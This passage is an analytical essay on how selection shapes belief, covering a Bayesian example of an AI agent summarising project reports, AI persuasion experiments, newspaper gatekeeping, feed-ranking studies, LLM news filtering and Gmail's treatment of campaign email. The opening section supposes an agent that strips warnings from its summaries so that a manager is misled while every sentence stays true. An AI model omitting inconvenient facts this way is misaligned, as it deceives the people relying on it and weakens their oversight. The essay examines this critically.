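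### Five reports without a warning

Suppose a manager follows a project through five reports, which an AI agent summarises. From experience with similar projects, the manager estimates a 30% chance that this one is in trouble. Each report has a 60% chance of containing a warning if the project is in trouble, and a 10% chance if it is not, because people sometimes raise false alarms. The reports are otherwise independent.

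The manager reads five summaries and sees no warnings. If the agent passes on every warning, this is excellent news:

P(trouble | no warnings) = (0.3 × 0.4⁵) / (0.3 × 0.4⁵ + 0.7 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.7%

If the agent removes every warning, perhaps because it summarises only progress against milestones, the manager will see no warnings whatever the state of the project. Their absence is then no evidence either way, and the manager should still put the chance of trouble at 30%. If the agent instead removes 80% of the warnings at random, the chance of seeing one in any report falls from 60% to 12% for a troubled project and from 10% to 2% for a sound one. The manager should then put the chance of trouble at about 20%.

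| What the agent does with warnings | Chance of seeing none if the project is in trouble | Chance of seeing none if it is not | Correct belief that it is in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on all of them | 1% | 59% | 0.7% |
| Removes 80% of them | 53% | 90% | 20% |
| Removes all of them | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% likely to pass on all, 10% likely to remove all | 11% | 63% | 7% |

If the manager trusts an agent that removes every warning, they would expect fewer than one out of 100 such projects to be in trouble, when about 30 would be. This could happen even if every sentence in the summaries were true.

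The last row is for a manager who suspects, with 10% probability, that the agent removes all warnings. This suspicion raises the correct belief from 0.7% to 7%. If the manager would phone the project team whenever the risk exceeded 5%, they would now call. But if the agent is in fact reliable, the manager will phone about many projects that are fine, and the quiet summaries will save less time than they could.

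If Enke's results carry over to this case, many managers who knew that the agent removed every warning would correctly stay at 30%, and many others would drop to about 0.7%, instead of settling on a figure in between. A hint about the missing warnings would move some of those at 0.7% to 30%.

The manager is much better off if the agent drops whole reports and the manager knows that five were due. Suppose the agent discards exactly those reports that contain a warning, and three arrive. As in the unravelling argument, the manager can infer that the two missing reports contained warnings. This puts the chance of trouble at 58%, the same figure the manager would reach by reading all five. The manager can't make this inference from summaries that omit only the warning, or from an inbox where nobody knows how many messages to expect.

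### How omission compares with persuasion

An AI can also influence people by arguing with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. On average, the conversations moved them about 9 points relative to people who had no such conversation. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the shift was about 16 points.

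In the example of the five reports, a trusting manager's belief falls by 29 percentage points, but this doesn't show that omission is the stronger influence. The example assumes perfect trust, perfect arithmetic and a filter that catches every warning, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured real people's opinions on political questions they may have thought about for years. Enke also studied real people, but they were estimating numbers they had no opinion about.

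No experiment appears to have directly compared selecting what people see with trying to persuade them. Experiments that change social media feeds test how selection affects real opinions, but they have no second group that someone tries to persuade of the same thing. A fair comparison would ask everyone the same question, such as whether a project is in trouble. One group would read reports with the warnings filtered out, another would read all the reports and then talk to an AI that argued the project was fine, and a third would only read all the reports. The researchers could then tell everyone what had happened and see which group's beliefs recovered faster.

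Until someone runs such an experiment, persuasion and omission can be compared only by how they work. Persuasion can give people reasons. The models in the British experiments were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and a conversation changed people's views 40% to 50% more than a single written message did. Omission can't supply reasons in this way, and few people will come to support rent control because they didn't receive an email. A filter can show people only the articles in favour of rent control, but someone must already have written those articles.

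Omission also changes beliefs most when people expect to hear if something is wrong. Five reports without warnings reassure the manager because a troubled project would usually produce one. If warnings were equally rare for good and bad projects, removing them would not affect the manager's judgment. A persuader can raise a subject that the listener has never thought about, while a filter that hides all mention of a subject usually leaves people with their existing beliefs. Hiding news can still do serious harm if people would have acted on it.

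A single message through another channel can undo an omission. If an engineer mentions at lunch a problem the agent left out, the manager learns about it and may also start to doubt the agent. Persuasion can be a little harder to undo with facts, because the persuader may have prepared the listener to dismiss them.

When an agent omits something, the user has no text to dispute and no sign that anything is missing. People know when they have talked to a chatbot, and if they know that its operator wants to sell them something, they can discount what it says. But they have no particular reason to think about the operator's motives when a message never appears.

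Outsiders also have less to examine. Hackenburg and colleagues had transcripts, so they could check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims made by the models. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A fact-checker who checked the manager's five summaries in the same way might find no errors.

People can resist a persuasive message more easily when they have seen the best reply to it. An agent that controls both the conversation and the search results could make a moderately good argument and leave the article that rebuts it out of the results. The user could check every claim in the argument, find them all correct and still reach the wrong conclusion.

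## News editors, social media feeds and language models as selectors of news

Enke's participants estimated averages of numbers that meant nothing to them. News is a more realistic test of selection. Over the decades, researchers have recorded which stories a newspaper editor rejected, changed what thousands of people saw in their social media feeds, and compared language models' choices of stories with those of journalists.

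### Mr. Gates and his box of rejected stories

In February 1949 the journalism researcher David Manning White persuaded a newspaper editor to spend a week saving everything he rejected. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, was the wire editor of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 in a Midwestern city. He chose national and international stories from the copy that three press agencies sent. White knew Kurt Lewin from the University of Iowa and wanted to observe one of the gatekeepers Lewin had described.

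*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), a reprint of White's 1950 article, describes how Mr. Gates recorded why he rejected stories. He put them in a box by his desk instead of the waste basket. At one in the morning, when his pages were finished, he went through the box and wrote his reason on each story, if he could remember it. This took him up to two hours a night.

The agencies sent about 12,000 column inches that week, and Mr. Gates printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. He gave 1,333 reasons for rejecting the rest:

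| Reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| No space, or would use if there were space | 640 |
| Not worth reporting (dull, vague, trivial, propaganda and so on) | 423 |
| Waiting for a later version or for the outcome | 172 |
| Too far away or too regional | 76 |
| Used another agency's version | 20 |
| Ran as the main headline the day before | 1 |
| "I missed this one" | 1 |

Mr. Gates admitted a mistake in only one of his notes. He may have made many more without recording them, since he reviewed his own decisions only a few hours later, before anyone could know which stories would turn out to matter.

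White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, and some of Mr. Gates's notes support him. Mr. Gates rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and marked another, about a pension proposal called the Townsend Plan, "Never use this". But nearly half of his reasons for rejecting stories were about space. These are harder to interpret, because a page runs out of space only after the editor has chosen other stories to fill it.

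An editor's written reason for rejecting a story can reveal little about the decision. Samuel Stritch, an American cardinal, complained that the press agencies were not telling readers about restrictions on reporters at the trial of another cardinal, József Mindszenty. Each of the three agencies sent a story about the complaint. Mr. Gates rejected the first as propaganda, the second as propaganda for which he had no space, and the third with only the words "Would pass". He also told White that he was prejudiced against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". Someone who read only the third note would not know that this prejudice might have played a part.

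A story's chances also depended on when it arrived. One that could make the front page at 7:30 in the evening might not be worth the remaining space at 11. On 9 February, 37 of the 247 stories the editor left out came in after he had laid out the front page. Any digest with a fixed number of places has the same problem if the agent fills them as items arrive.

Mr. Gates said that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but in White's figures they made up 35% of the copy he received and only 23% of what he printed. He used about 7% of the human interest copy, the lowest rate for any category, compared with 31% of the science copy. Duplicates may explain part of this, since all three agencies were covering the Mindszenty trial heavily. Even so, Mr. Gates described his own choices inaccurately, and people who want to know what an AI agent favours would probably also learn more by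 counting what it passes than by asking it.

Later scholars thought White had overstated the role of one editor. The main objection in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) is that Mr. Gates mostly chose between similar agency stories and largely reproduced the agencies' own mix of subjects. White's table supports this, except for human interest stories. Labour news was 5.5% of both what he received and what he printed, and disasters were 3.4% of both. Walter Gieber studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin and found that they made similar choices and did little to question what the agencies sent. People who handled the news before it reached these editors had therefore done much of the selecting.

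The communication scholar Pamela Shoemaker drew attention to routines, such as deadlines and the division of reporters into beats, which influence what gets printed whoever the editor is. Reese and Ballinger describe a hierarchy of influences that runs from journalists' personal views through routines, the news organisation and outside pressures to ideology. Shoemaker and her colleagues later compared these influences in coverage of bills before Congress. A bill's newsworthiness significantly affected how much coverage it got, while the journalists' personal characteristics did not.

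The same may be true of triage agents. The search engine that supplies an agent's stories, and how many its digest has room for, could matter as much as the model it uses.

Personal views can still affect the result, as White knew from experience. On the copy desk of a newspaper in Peoria, Illinois, he edited the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative he disliked. White tried to be objective, but his managing editor noticed that the columns had been getting shorter for weeks. White said he was cutting passages that would offend readers, though he later accepted that his liberal politics had affected his editing. The managing editor could notice the cuts because columns have a usual length. A gradual reduction in a news digest's stories about, say, pensions would be much harder to spot, because there is no usual number to compare it with.

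### What happens when researchers change a feed

Social media platforms rank posts for each user, largely by how likely each post is to keep that user engaged. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Researchers can measure a ranking's effects by randomly assigning some users a different feed and comparing them with everyone else.

For years, Twitter ran a trial in which it kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compares those accounts' feeds with ranked ones. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream political right more than that of the left. This is evidence of what people saw, but not of whether their opinions changed.

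During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, as Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. These users spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than participants who kept the ordinary ranked feed. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

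On Facebook, they also saw 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Other experiments in the same project had similar results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months, with no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, with no measurable effect on attitudes even among people who had previously seen a lot of that content.

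Results differed on X, formerly Twitter. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users in summer 2023 to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The study ran without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed it. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, while the share from political activists was higher in the ranked feed, at 27% compared with 22%.

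People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in political attitudes.

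Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those accounts in a chronological feed. After seven weeks of ranking, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't switched. Turning off ranking therefore doesn't restore people's earlier feeds. However, the two groups had initially chosen different feeds, so some unmeasured difference between them might also contribute.

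AI agents could have lasting effects of this kind. Someone who relies on an agent's digest for a year may cancel newsletters that the digest never mentions, and those subscriptions will stay cancelled even if the person stops using the agent.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to change X feeds without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feeds to the model. The model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in another.

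The study lasted ten days, with altered feeds for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Where the extension moved hostile posts down, people saw 91% fewer of them and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Where it added hostile posts, people saw 23% more of them and ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

These shifts are small, at two degrees out of 100, although Piccardi and colleagues equate them with three years or more of change in American polarisation. The data for the reduced feed are compatible with a shift of anywhere from 0.15 to about 4 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

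| Change to the feed | Time | What people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: chronological instead of ranked (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | Untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% | None detected |
| Facebook: fewer like-minded sources (Iyer) | 3 months | Down by about a third | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram: fewer untrustworthy sources (Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues) | Several months | Down about 70% | None detected |
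| X: ranked instead of chronological (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | News organisations' posts down 58% | More conservative on policies and current events; no change in party loyalty |
| X: chronological instead of ranked (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | More posts from news organisations | None detected |
| X: fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | Down 91% | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
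| X: more hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | Up 23% | 2.5 degrees colder |

People seem to notice little of this. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of Piccardi's participants said they had noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a three-week audit of X, found that switching people between the ranked and chronological feeds barely changed their view of the platform. The ranked feed contained less news, but that news was slightly more reliable and less extreme.

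### Why attitudes move so little

Some large changes in exposure are large only in percentage terms. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of what people saw on Facebook. A 69% increase raises that from 26 posts in every 1,000 to 44, which leaves most of the feed unchanged.

People also get information elsewhere. Suppose like-minded sources supply 54% of someone's Facebook feed, and Facebook provides a fifth of that person's political information. An experiment that cuts the 54% to 36% lowers the like-minded share of all their political information by less than four percentage points. Some people who lost their ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also ranked content.

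The result also depends on what people are asked. The opinions that changed on X, about a recent investigation and a foreign leader, are easier to sway than party loyalty, which builds up over many years and rarely shifts in a few weeks.

Someone whose agent hides a letter from the landlord may never see it, because the letter usually arrives in only one place, whereas news of an election reaches people through television, friends and many websites.

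Feeds may change people's knowledge more easily than their attitudes. In another of the Meta experiments, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which more than halved the political news they saw. The participants knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Iyer notes that the loss of knowledge was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble all Facebook users.

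### What short experiments can't show

A ranking algorithm that has shaped someone's feed for ten years may have had most of its effect before a three-month experiment begins. Gauthier's results suggest that removing it then is a poor way to measure that effect. A better test would start with people who have never used a ranked feed, but few active social media users fit that description.

An experiment on some users also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. Iyer points out that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, and those friends could only share what they had seen. Publishers also had no reason to write differently for the participants. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, friends and publishers would probably adapt.

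The timing of a study can also affect its results. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) notes that a temporary measure by Facebook may have caused the low level of untrustworthy content in its ranked feed in 2020. The chronological feed might have compared better in a normal year. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how a chronological feed affects retweeting. The feed reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of the months, so a trial confined to one of those months would have found the opposite of the average effect.

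The participants were also unusual. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the experiment on reshared posts agreed to take part, and they used Facebook far more than average. The results from X may not apply to people who rarely open it.

### Language models compared with editors

A language model can read every story that comes in, which Mr. Gates could hardly have done with care. To test whether a model chooses well, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a filter that searched trade articles for examples of newsrooms using AI and scored each one from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness.

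Finding the examples was fairly easy. Three of the researchers had picked out 75 examples from 20 articles. The best of five OpenAI models, o3, found 72 of them and raised seven false alarms. GPT-4o missed 24. GPT-5, though newer than o3, missed 15 and raised 24 false alarms.

Judging newsworthiness was much harder. The models matched the researchers' average rating exactly between 14% and 46% of the time. They came within one point between 72% and 92% of the time, but this is a weak test on a five-point scale, because someone who rated everything 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. All five models predicted the ratings less accurately than if they had given every item the researchers' overall average score. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, so the models had no clear right answer to match.

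Hagar and colleagues then ran the filter with o3 on live news for a week, at about 15 cents a run. It went through 89 articles and found 274 examples. One of the researchers, who reports on the subject, rated a random sample of 20. The average scores were close, at 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but the model gave a 4 or higher to only half of the items that the reporter rated that high. A digest limited to the model's top-rated items would have left out the other half, though 20 items are too few for a precise estimate.

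In these disagreements, the model tended to overrate ideas that sounded novel but were vague, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and to underrate less sophisticated tools that were having a real effect in newsrooms. Reporters know that a lead with no named source or working example may take days to follow up and come to nothing. In a general news digest, the same tendency could rank a startling laboratory demonstration above a dull change to benefit rules that will affect the reader next month.

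The filter was still useful, because three of the items were new to the reporter and both rated them highly. Its only drawback as an addition to the reporter's own reading was the time spent checking its suggestions, but it would have missed too much to replace that reading.

Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, compared language models with a larger group of journalists. They recruited 30 editors from European public broadcasters, and 27 took part. The editors rated 30 news articles on four criteria: depth of analysis, diversity, relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to problems. Eight language models rated the same articles, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

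The editors' scores differed widely. One editor's averages ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 depending on the criterion, while another's were mostly above 3. The panel's average was much more reliable than any one editor's scores, especially on depth of analysis, which is a reason to compare models with a panel. But a model that matches the panel may still disagree with a particular editor most of the time.

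Mel and Noir compared each model's five highest-rated articles with those of the panel of editors. Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo matched four of the editors' five, three other models matched three, and the remaining three matched two. Picking five of the 30 articles at random would match fewer than one on average, so even the weakest models did better than chance.

The models often made the same mistakes. Seven of the eight left out an article that the editors had placed in their top five, and six chose an article that the editors had not. With so few articles this may be a coincidence, and the omitted article was only fifth on the editors' list. But if models do tend to miss the same stories, checking one model's selection against another's will help less than one might hope. This would not be a new problem, since Gieber's wire editors also made similar choices to one another.

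Models have an advantage over Mr. Gates because Mel and Noir published the criteria, so anyone can argue about whether diversity should count for more. Mr. Gates's dislike of the Townsend Plan was private, so nobody could challenge it. The models also gave a rationale before each score, while Mr. Gates wrote his reasons from memory at the end of a shift. A rationale may still leave out what decided the score.

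These models all used the same instructions for every reader, but a chatbot that remembers its user can select different news for each person. Aisvarya Chandrasekar's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026, raises the concern that such tools may insulate people from the truth they are looking for.

A chatbot's memory of a user can affect which news it selects before it reads any articles. Suppose a user once asked for help with a letter opposing a local wind farm, and the chatbot stored this as an interest. Months later, the user asks for the week's energy news. The chatbot might search for "wind farm objections" instead of "energy", and so miss reports that bills fell after a wind farm opened elsewhere. A ranked feed also learns from what people click, but a chatbot can use what they told it in confidence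 as well, and it may be wrong about why they said it. For example, the user might have been writing the letter for a neighbour.

People want some of this tailoring. A nurse and a farmer need different news, and a digest that ignored the difference would waste their time. But the same memory can hold both a fact about someone's job and a guess about their opinions, and the digest doesn't show which of them kept a story out.

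### The front page, the feed and the private digest

Mr. Gates had a great deal of power over 30,000 families, but anyone could buy the paper and see what was on the front page. Cardinal Stritch, or any reader who also bought a Chicago paper, could see what was missing. White wondered whether a wire editor could play down a story that the local radio station and papers from nearby cities were playing up. An editor who ignored a major story for long would at least have had to explain why to his boss.

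Every user sees a different feed, which makes such comparisons harder. But a feed continues for as long as the user keeps scrolling. Piccardi's participants, who looked at 158 posts a day on average, could still reach the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough, though a post moved from tenth to fiftieth place is less likely to get attention. X users in 2023 could also switch to the other feed and see a different selection. Gauthier and colleagues used this to record the first 100 posts that hundreds of people would see under each setting.

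Part of the appeal of a ten-story digest is that it ends, as a newspaper front page does. But only one person sees a private digest, whereas a newspaper's readers all see the same front page. To find an eleventh story, the digest's reader has to ask for more or look elsewhere, and a good digest gives them little reason to do either.

With private digests, an agent's misjgudment of one reader doesn't affect the other 29,999 families, whereas everyone who relied on Mr. Gates missed the news about the Townsend Plan. This protection is much weaker if millions of digests come from a few models that tend to overlook the same kinds of stories. Most of the digests could then omit the same story, and each reader would see only their own digest.

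Two colleagues who compared their digests would struggle to explain why a story appeared in only one of them. The reason might be their different jobs, something a chatbot remembered, a fault in the model, or chance, since a model can give different answers to the same request. White found out what a town's newspaper left out by studying the stories one editor rejected in a week. A similar study of digests would require access to what many people's agents had read and discarded, including some private mail.

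## Whose email gets through: Gmail's spam filter and campaign mail

Email is easier to study than a private news digest because most services put the messages they reject in a spam folder, where the account owner can count them. In 2020 four computer scientists at North Carolina State University opened accounts on three services and counted the campaign emails that went to spam. They found that Gmail treated Republican and Democratic mail very differently. Republicans have since taken their complaints to two federal agencies and two courts, but nobody has established what caused the difference.

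### The same campaigns on three services

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) signed up 102 new accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, for mail from Joe Biden, Donald Trump and 234 candidates for Congress. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. The researchers gave the account holders different names, ages and genders, but these made no difference to the results.

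They left 22 accounts on each service untouched, to see what the filters did without any guidance from a user:

| Service | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlook | 95.8% | 75.4% |
| Yahoo | 14.2 points more than Republican mail | 14.2 points less than Democratic mail |

Gmail had the largest gap between the parties, at 59 percentage points compared with 20 for Outlook. But the relative difference in what reached the inbox was larger on Outlook, where Republican emails were nearly six times as likely as Democratic ones to get through (25% and 4%). On Gmail, Democratic emails were nearly three times as likely to get through (92% and 32%).

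Democrats and Republicans don't send the same emails, so Iqbal and colleagues looked for emails that resembled each other. They used propensity score matching, a method for making fairer comparisons when a controlled experiment is impossible. For Gmail it worked like this:

1. They measured ten features of each email, such as its length and its number of links, images and words in capitals.
2. From these features they calculated the probability that the email came from a Republican.
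3. They paired each Republican email with a Democratic one that had nearly the same probability, and discarded emails that had no partner.
4. They compared the spam rates of the two matched groups.

They then did the same for six groups of topics, such as fundraising and voter turnout, using the frequency of typical words instead of the ten features.

In most of these seven comparisons, the gap on Gmail stayed close to its original size. In two, it shrank by 16 or 17 points but remained above 40 points. Those two comparisons left out many Republican emails on subjects such as Senator Lindsey Graham and the "radical left", because Democrats wrote too little about those subjects to provide matches. Gmail had sent almost all of the omitted emails to spam.

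The text and layout of the emails therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap. But matching accounts only for what the researchers measured, and Google (2022) told regulators that its filter relies heavily on other things. These include the reputation of the sender's domain (the part of an address after the @), whether a bulk sender has proved its identity, and above all what users do with the mail. If thousands of people have reported one campaign's earlier emails as spam, its next appeal may go to spam while an almost identical one from another campaign reaches the inbox.

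Iqbal and colleagues accept that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam. They also say they have no reason to believe the companies created the differences deliberately.

### What a user could do about it

The remaining 12 accounts on each service tested three things a user might do, with four accounts for each. On Gmail, the results were:

| What the researchers did | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam |
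|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Read every email, daily | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Moved the whole inbox to spam, every five days | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox, every five days | 0% | 5.3% |

Iqbal and colleagues count the last two rows as large reductions in bias because the gap between the parties fell from 59 points to 30 and 5. But when they moved the emails in their inbox to spam, the gap shrank mainly because Gmail began sending Democratic mail to spam too, and a filter that hid everything would have no gap.

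Reading messages in the spam folder changed almost nothing, even on Gmail. Moving them out helped far more. Gmail responded after the first round, but Outlook and Yahoo barely responded. A Republican voter on Gmail therefore had to open the spam folder and move the messages, and Iqbal and colleagues note that people rarely open that folder.

### The complaint to the election regulator

In April 2022 three Republican committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Companies may not give federal candidates money or free services. The committees argued that by hiding Republican email, Google had in effect made an illegal contribution to Biden and other Democrats.

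Google replied that it applies the same filter to everyone, including its own bulk mail from YouTube. It also objected that 34 Gmail accounts were very few compared with 1.5 billion users. But the 22 untouched accounts gave similar results, so adding more would probably have changed little. A more serious limitation is that these accounts were all new and their owners did nothing with them. A real supporter may have a candidate in their contacts list, which generally keeps that candidate's mail out of spam.

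The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023. In its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), it reasoned mainly that help for a candidate is a contribution only if someone gives it to influence an election, and it accepted that Google filters spam for commercial reasons. On this reasoning, a filter could harm one party badly without breaking the law. The FEC also pointed out that the study showed only a correlation between party and filtering, though it noted that Google had not explained in any detail why the two parties' emails fared so differently.

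### Why a sender had no claim

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022 (Fortune, 2022). It alleged that Gmail had sent the committee's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September that year. The RNC claimed that Google did this intentionally, to suppress its political speech and income (*Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2023).

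The RNC had several pieces of circumstantial evidence. Courthouse News reports its argument that Gmail tended to divert its emails to spam at the end of the month, when it raised the most money, and that no other email provider did the same. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes further allegations. The RNC said the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it then sent more email before the November election. It also said that it had targeted people who had recently engaged with it, and that its spam rate was within the suggested limits according to Google's own data.

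Some of this could have an innocent explanation. In the 2020 study, Gmail tended to mark a larger share of both parties' mail as spam in weeks when they sent more, so a burst of fundraising at the end of a month might trigger the filter. The RNC's larger mailings in the autumn count against this explanation, if they really reached inboxes. The timing of the lawsuit would fit either a deliberate policy that Google dropped when someone noticed or a fault that engineers fixed once the complaint reached them. The low rate of spam reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because people don't report messages that are already in the spam folder.

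Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed some of the RNC's claims against Google in 2023 and the rest in 2024, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. He called the claims "pure speculation" and said they lacked facts from which he could infer hostility or bad faith, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026).

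On 16 January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) turns largely on the fact that filtering is a service Google provides to Gmail users, and the RNC is not one. The judges rejected each claim in turn:

- **Common carriage.** The RNC compared Gmail to businesses that carry people or messages for the public and owe special duties to those they serve. The judges called this an imperfect fit for email. Even if it did fit, the RNC did not use Gmail to send its messages.
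- **Negligence.** Google owed the RNC no duty of care. The judges thought the economic harm uncertain, and feared that such a duty would discourage useful spam filtering.
- **Discrimination.** California's civil rights act covers people who deal with a business or intend to, and the RNC did not claim to have done either.
- **Unfair competition.** A court can order a company to stop only if the misconduct threatens to continue. By the RNC's own account, the diversions had stopped in October 2022.
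- **Deliberate interference with fundraising.** This requires some other unlawful act, and the RNC had no other valid claim to supply one.

The ruling sets no precedent and doesn't decide whether Gmail treated Republican mail unfairly. Both courts considered only whether the RNC's allegations, if true, would give it a case, and neither heard evidence about why the emails went to spam.

Spam filters are hard to challenge in practice. A large sender can often tell that something is wrong because fewer people open its mail or donate. The recipients, as Google's users, may be in a better legal position than the sender, but few of them know which emails they didn't see.

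The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could act on behalf of recipients. In August 2025, its chairman warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be unfair or deceptive (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). He argued that users expect to hear from the candidates they have chosen. Under the law he cited, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Recipients can't easily avoid harm from an email that is hidden from them. But as evidence that Gmail's filtering was partisan, Ferguson relied mainly on a newspaper report, comments from Republican committees and the RNC's lawsuit, rather than tests by the commission.

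### Bad mailing lists or a biased filter

The newspaper report was about WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform. In summer 2025, Gmail put warnings on emails with WinRed links but allegedly let through similar emails with links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent.

Spam specialists blamed WinRed's mailing methods. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed the founders of Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spamtraps, which are unused addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. A sender who reaches many of them has probably bought a list or collected addresses from the web. WinRed's emails hit the company's traps far more often than ActBlue's. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the Dutch blocklist SURBL, reported the same pattern and said his company didn't care about the emails' content.

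The spamtrap hits are good evidence that WinRed's emails were going to people who hadn't asked for them. They are weaker evidence of how the platforms compare, because the number of hits also depends on how much mail each platform's users send. The data is from 2025, so it can't explain what Gmail did in 2020 or 2022.

A New York Post report, reposted by the Alex Horton Blog (2025), says that Gmail was flagging WinRed's emails because it relied on SURBL's data. On 20 August SURBL agreed to take WinRed off its list, without explaining why WinRed had been on it. Google then confirmed that it had stopped using the data. For a time, a small Dutch company that few voters or candidates had heard of helped decide which American campaign emails people saw. Because a list like this can flag the links in an email, a candidate who mailed only willing supporters could still have emails flagged because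 of what others on the same platform did.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that this power is a problem even if the filtering is legitimate, because senders have so little leverage over the few companies involved. The complaint is reasonable, though a charity or a small shop could equally make it.

Bad mailing practices don't fully explain the 2020 results either. If Republicans had simply sent worse mail, all three services should have hidden more of it, but Outlook and Yahoo hid more Democratic mail. Perhaps the services weigh the same signals differently, or their users complain about different things. The idea that Google deliberately hid Republican mail also has a problem. Gmail let through almost all of that mail once a user moved it out of spam, so a plot would have relied on people not checking their spam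 folders.

A small difference in how senders behave can produce a large difference in results, because a filter has a cut-off. Suppose a filter hides a campaign's mail whenever more than 3 recipients in 1,000 report it as spam. One party's campaigns average 2.5 reports per 1,000 and the other's average 3.5. If individual campaigns vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter will hide the mail of 16% of the first party's campaigns and 84% of the second's, even though it has no information about party. A filter secretly set to penalise the second party could produce the same figures, so we can't tell from the figures alone which kind of filter it is.

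### Developments since the ruling

In March 2026 a project called Inbox.GOP said its test of more than 12,000 emails had confirmed a bias against Republican fundraising. According to Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, the test accounts regularly opened and clicked on all mail equally. This rules out the account owners' preference for one party's emails as an explanation, but not complaints from other users or differences in the senders' mailing lists.

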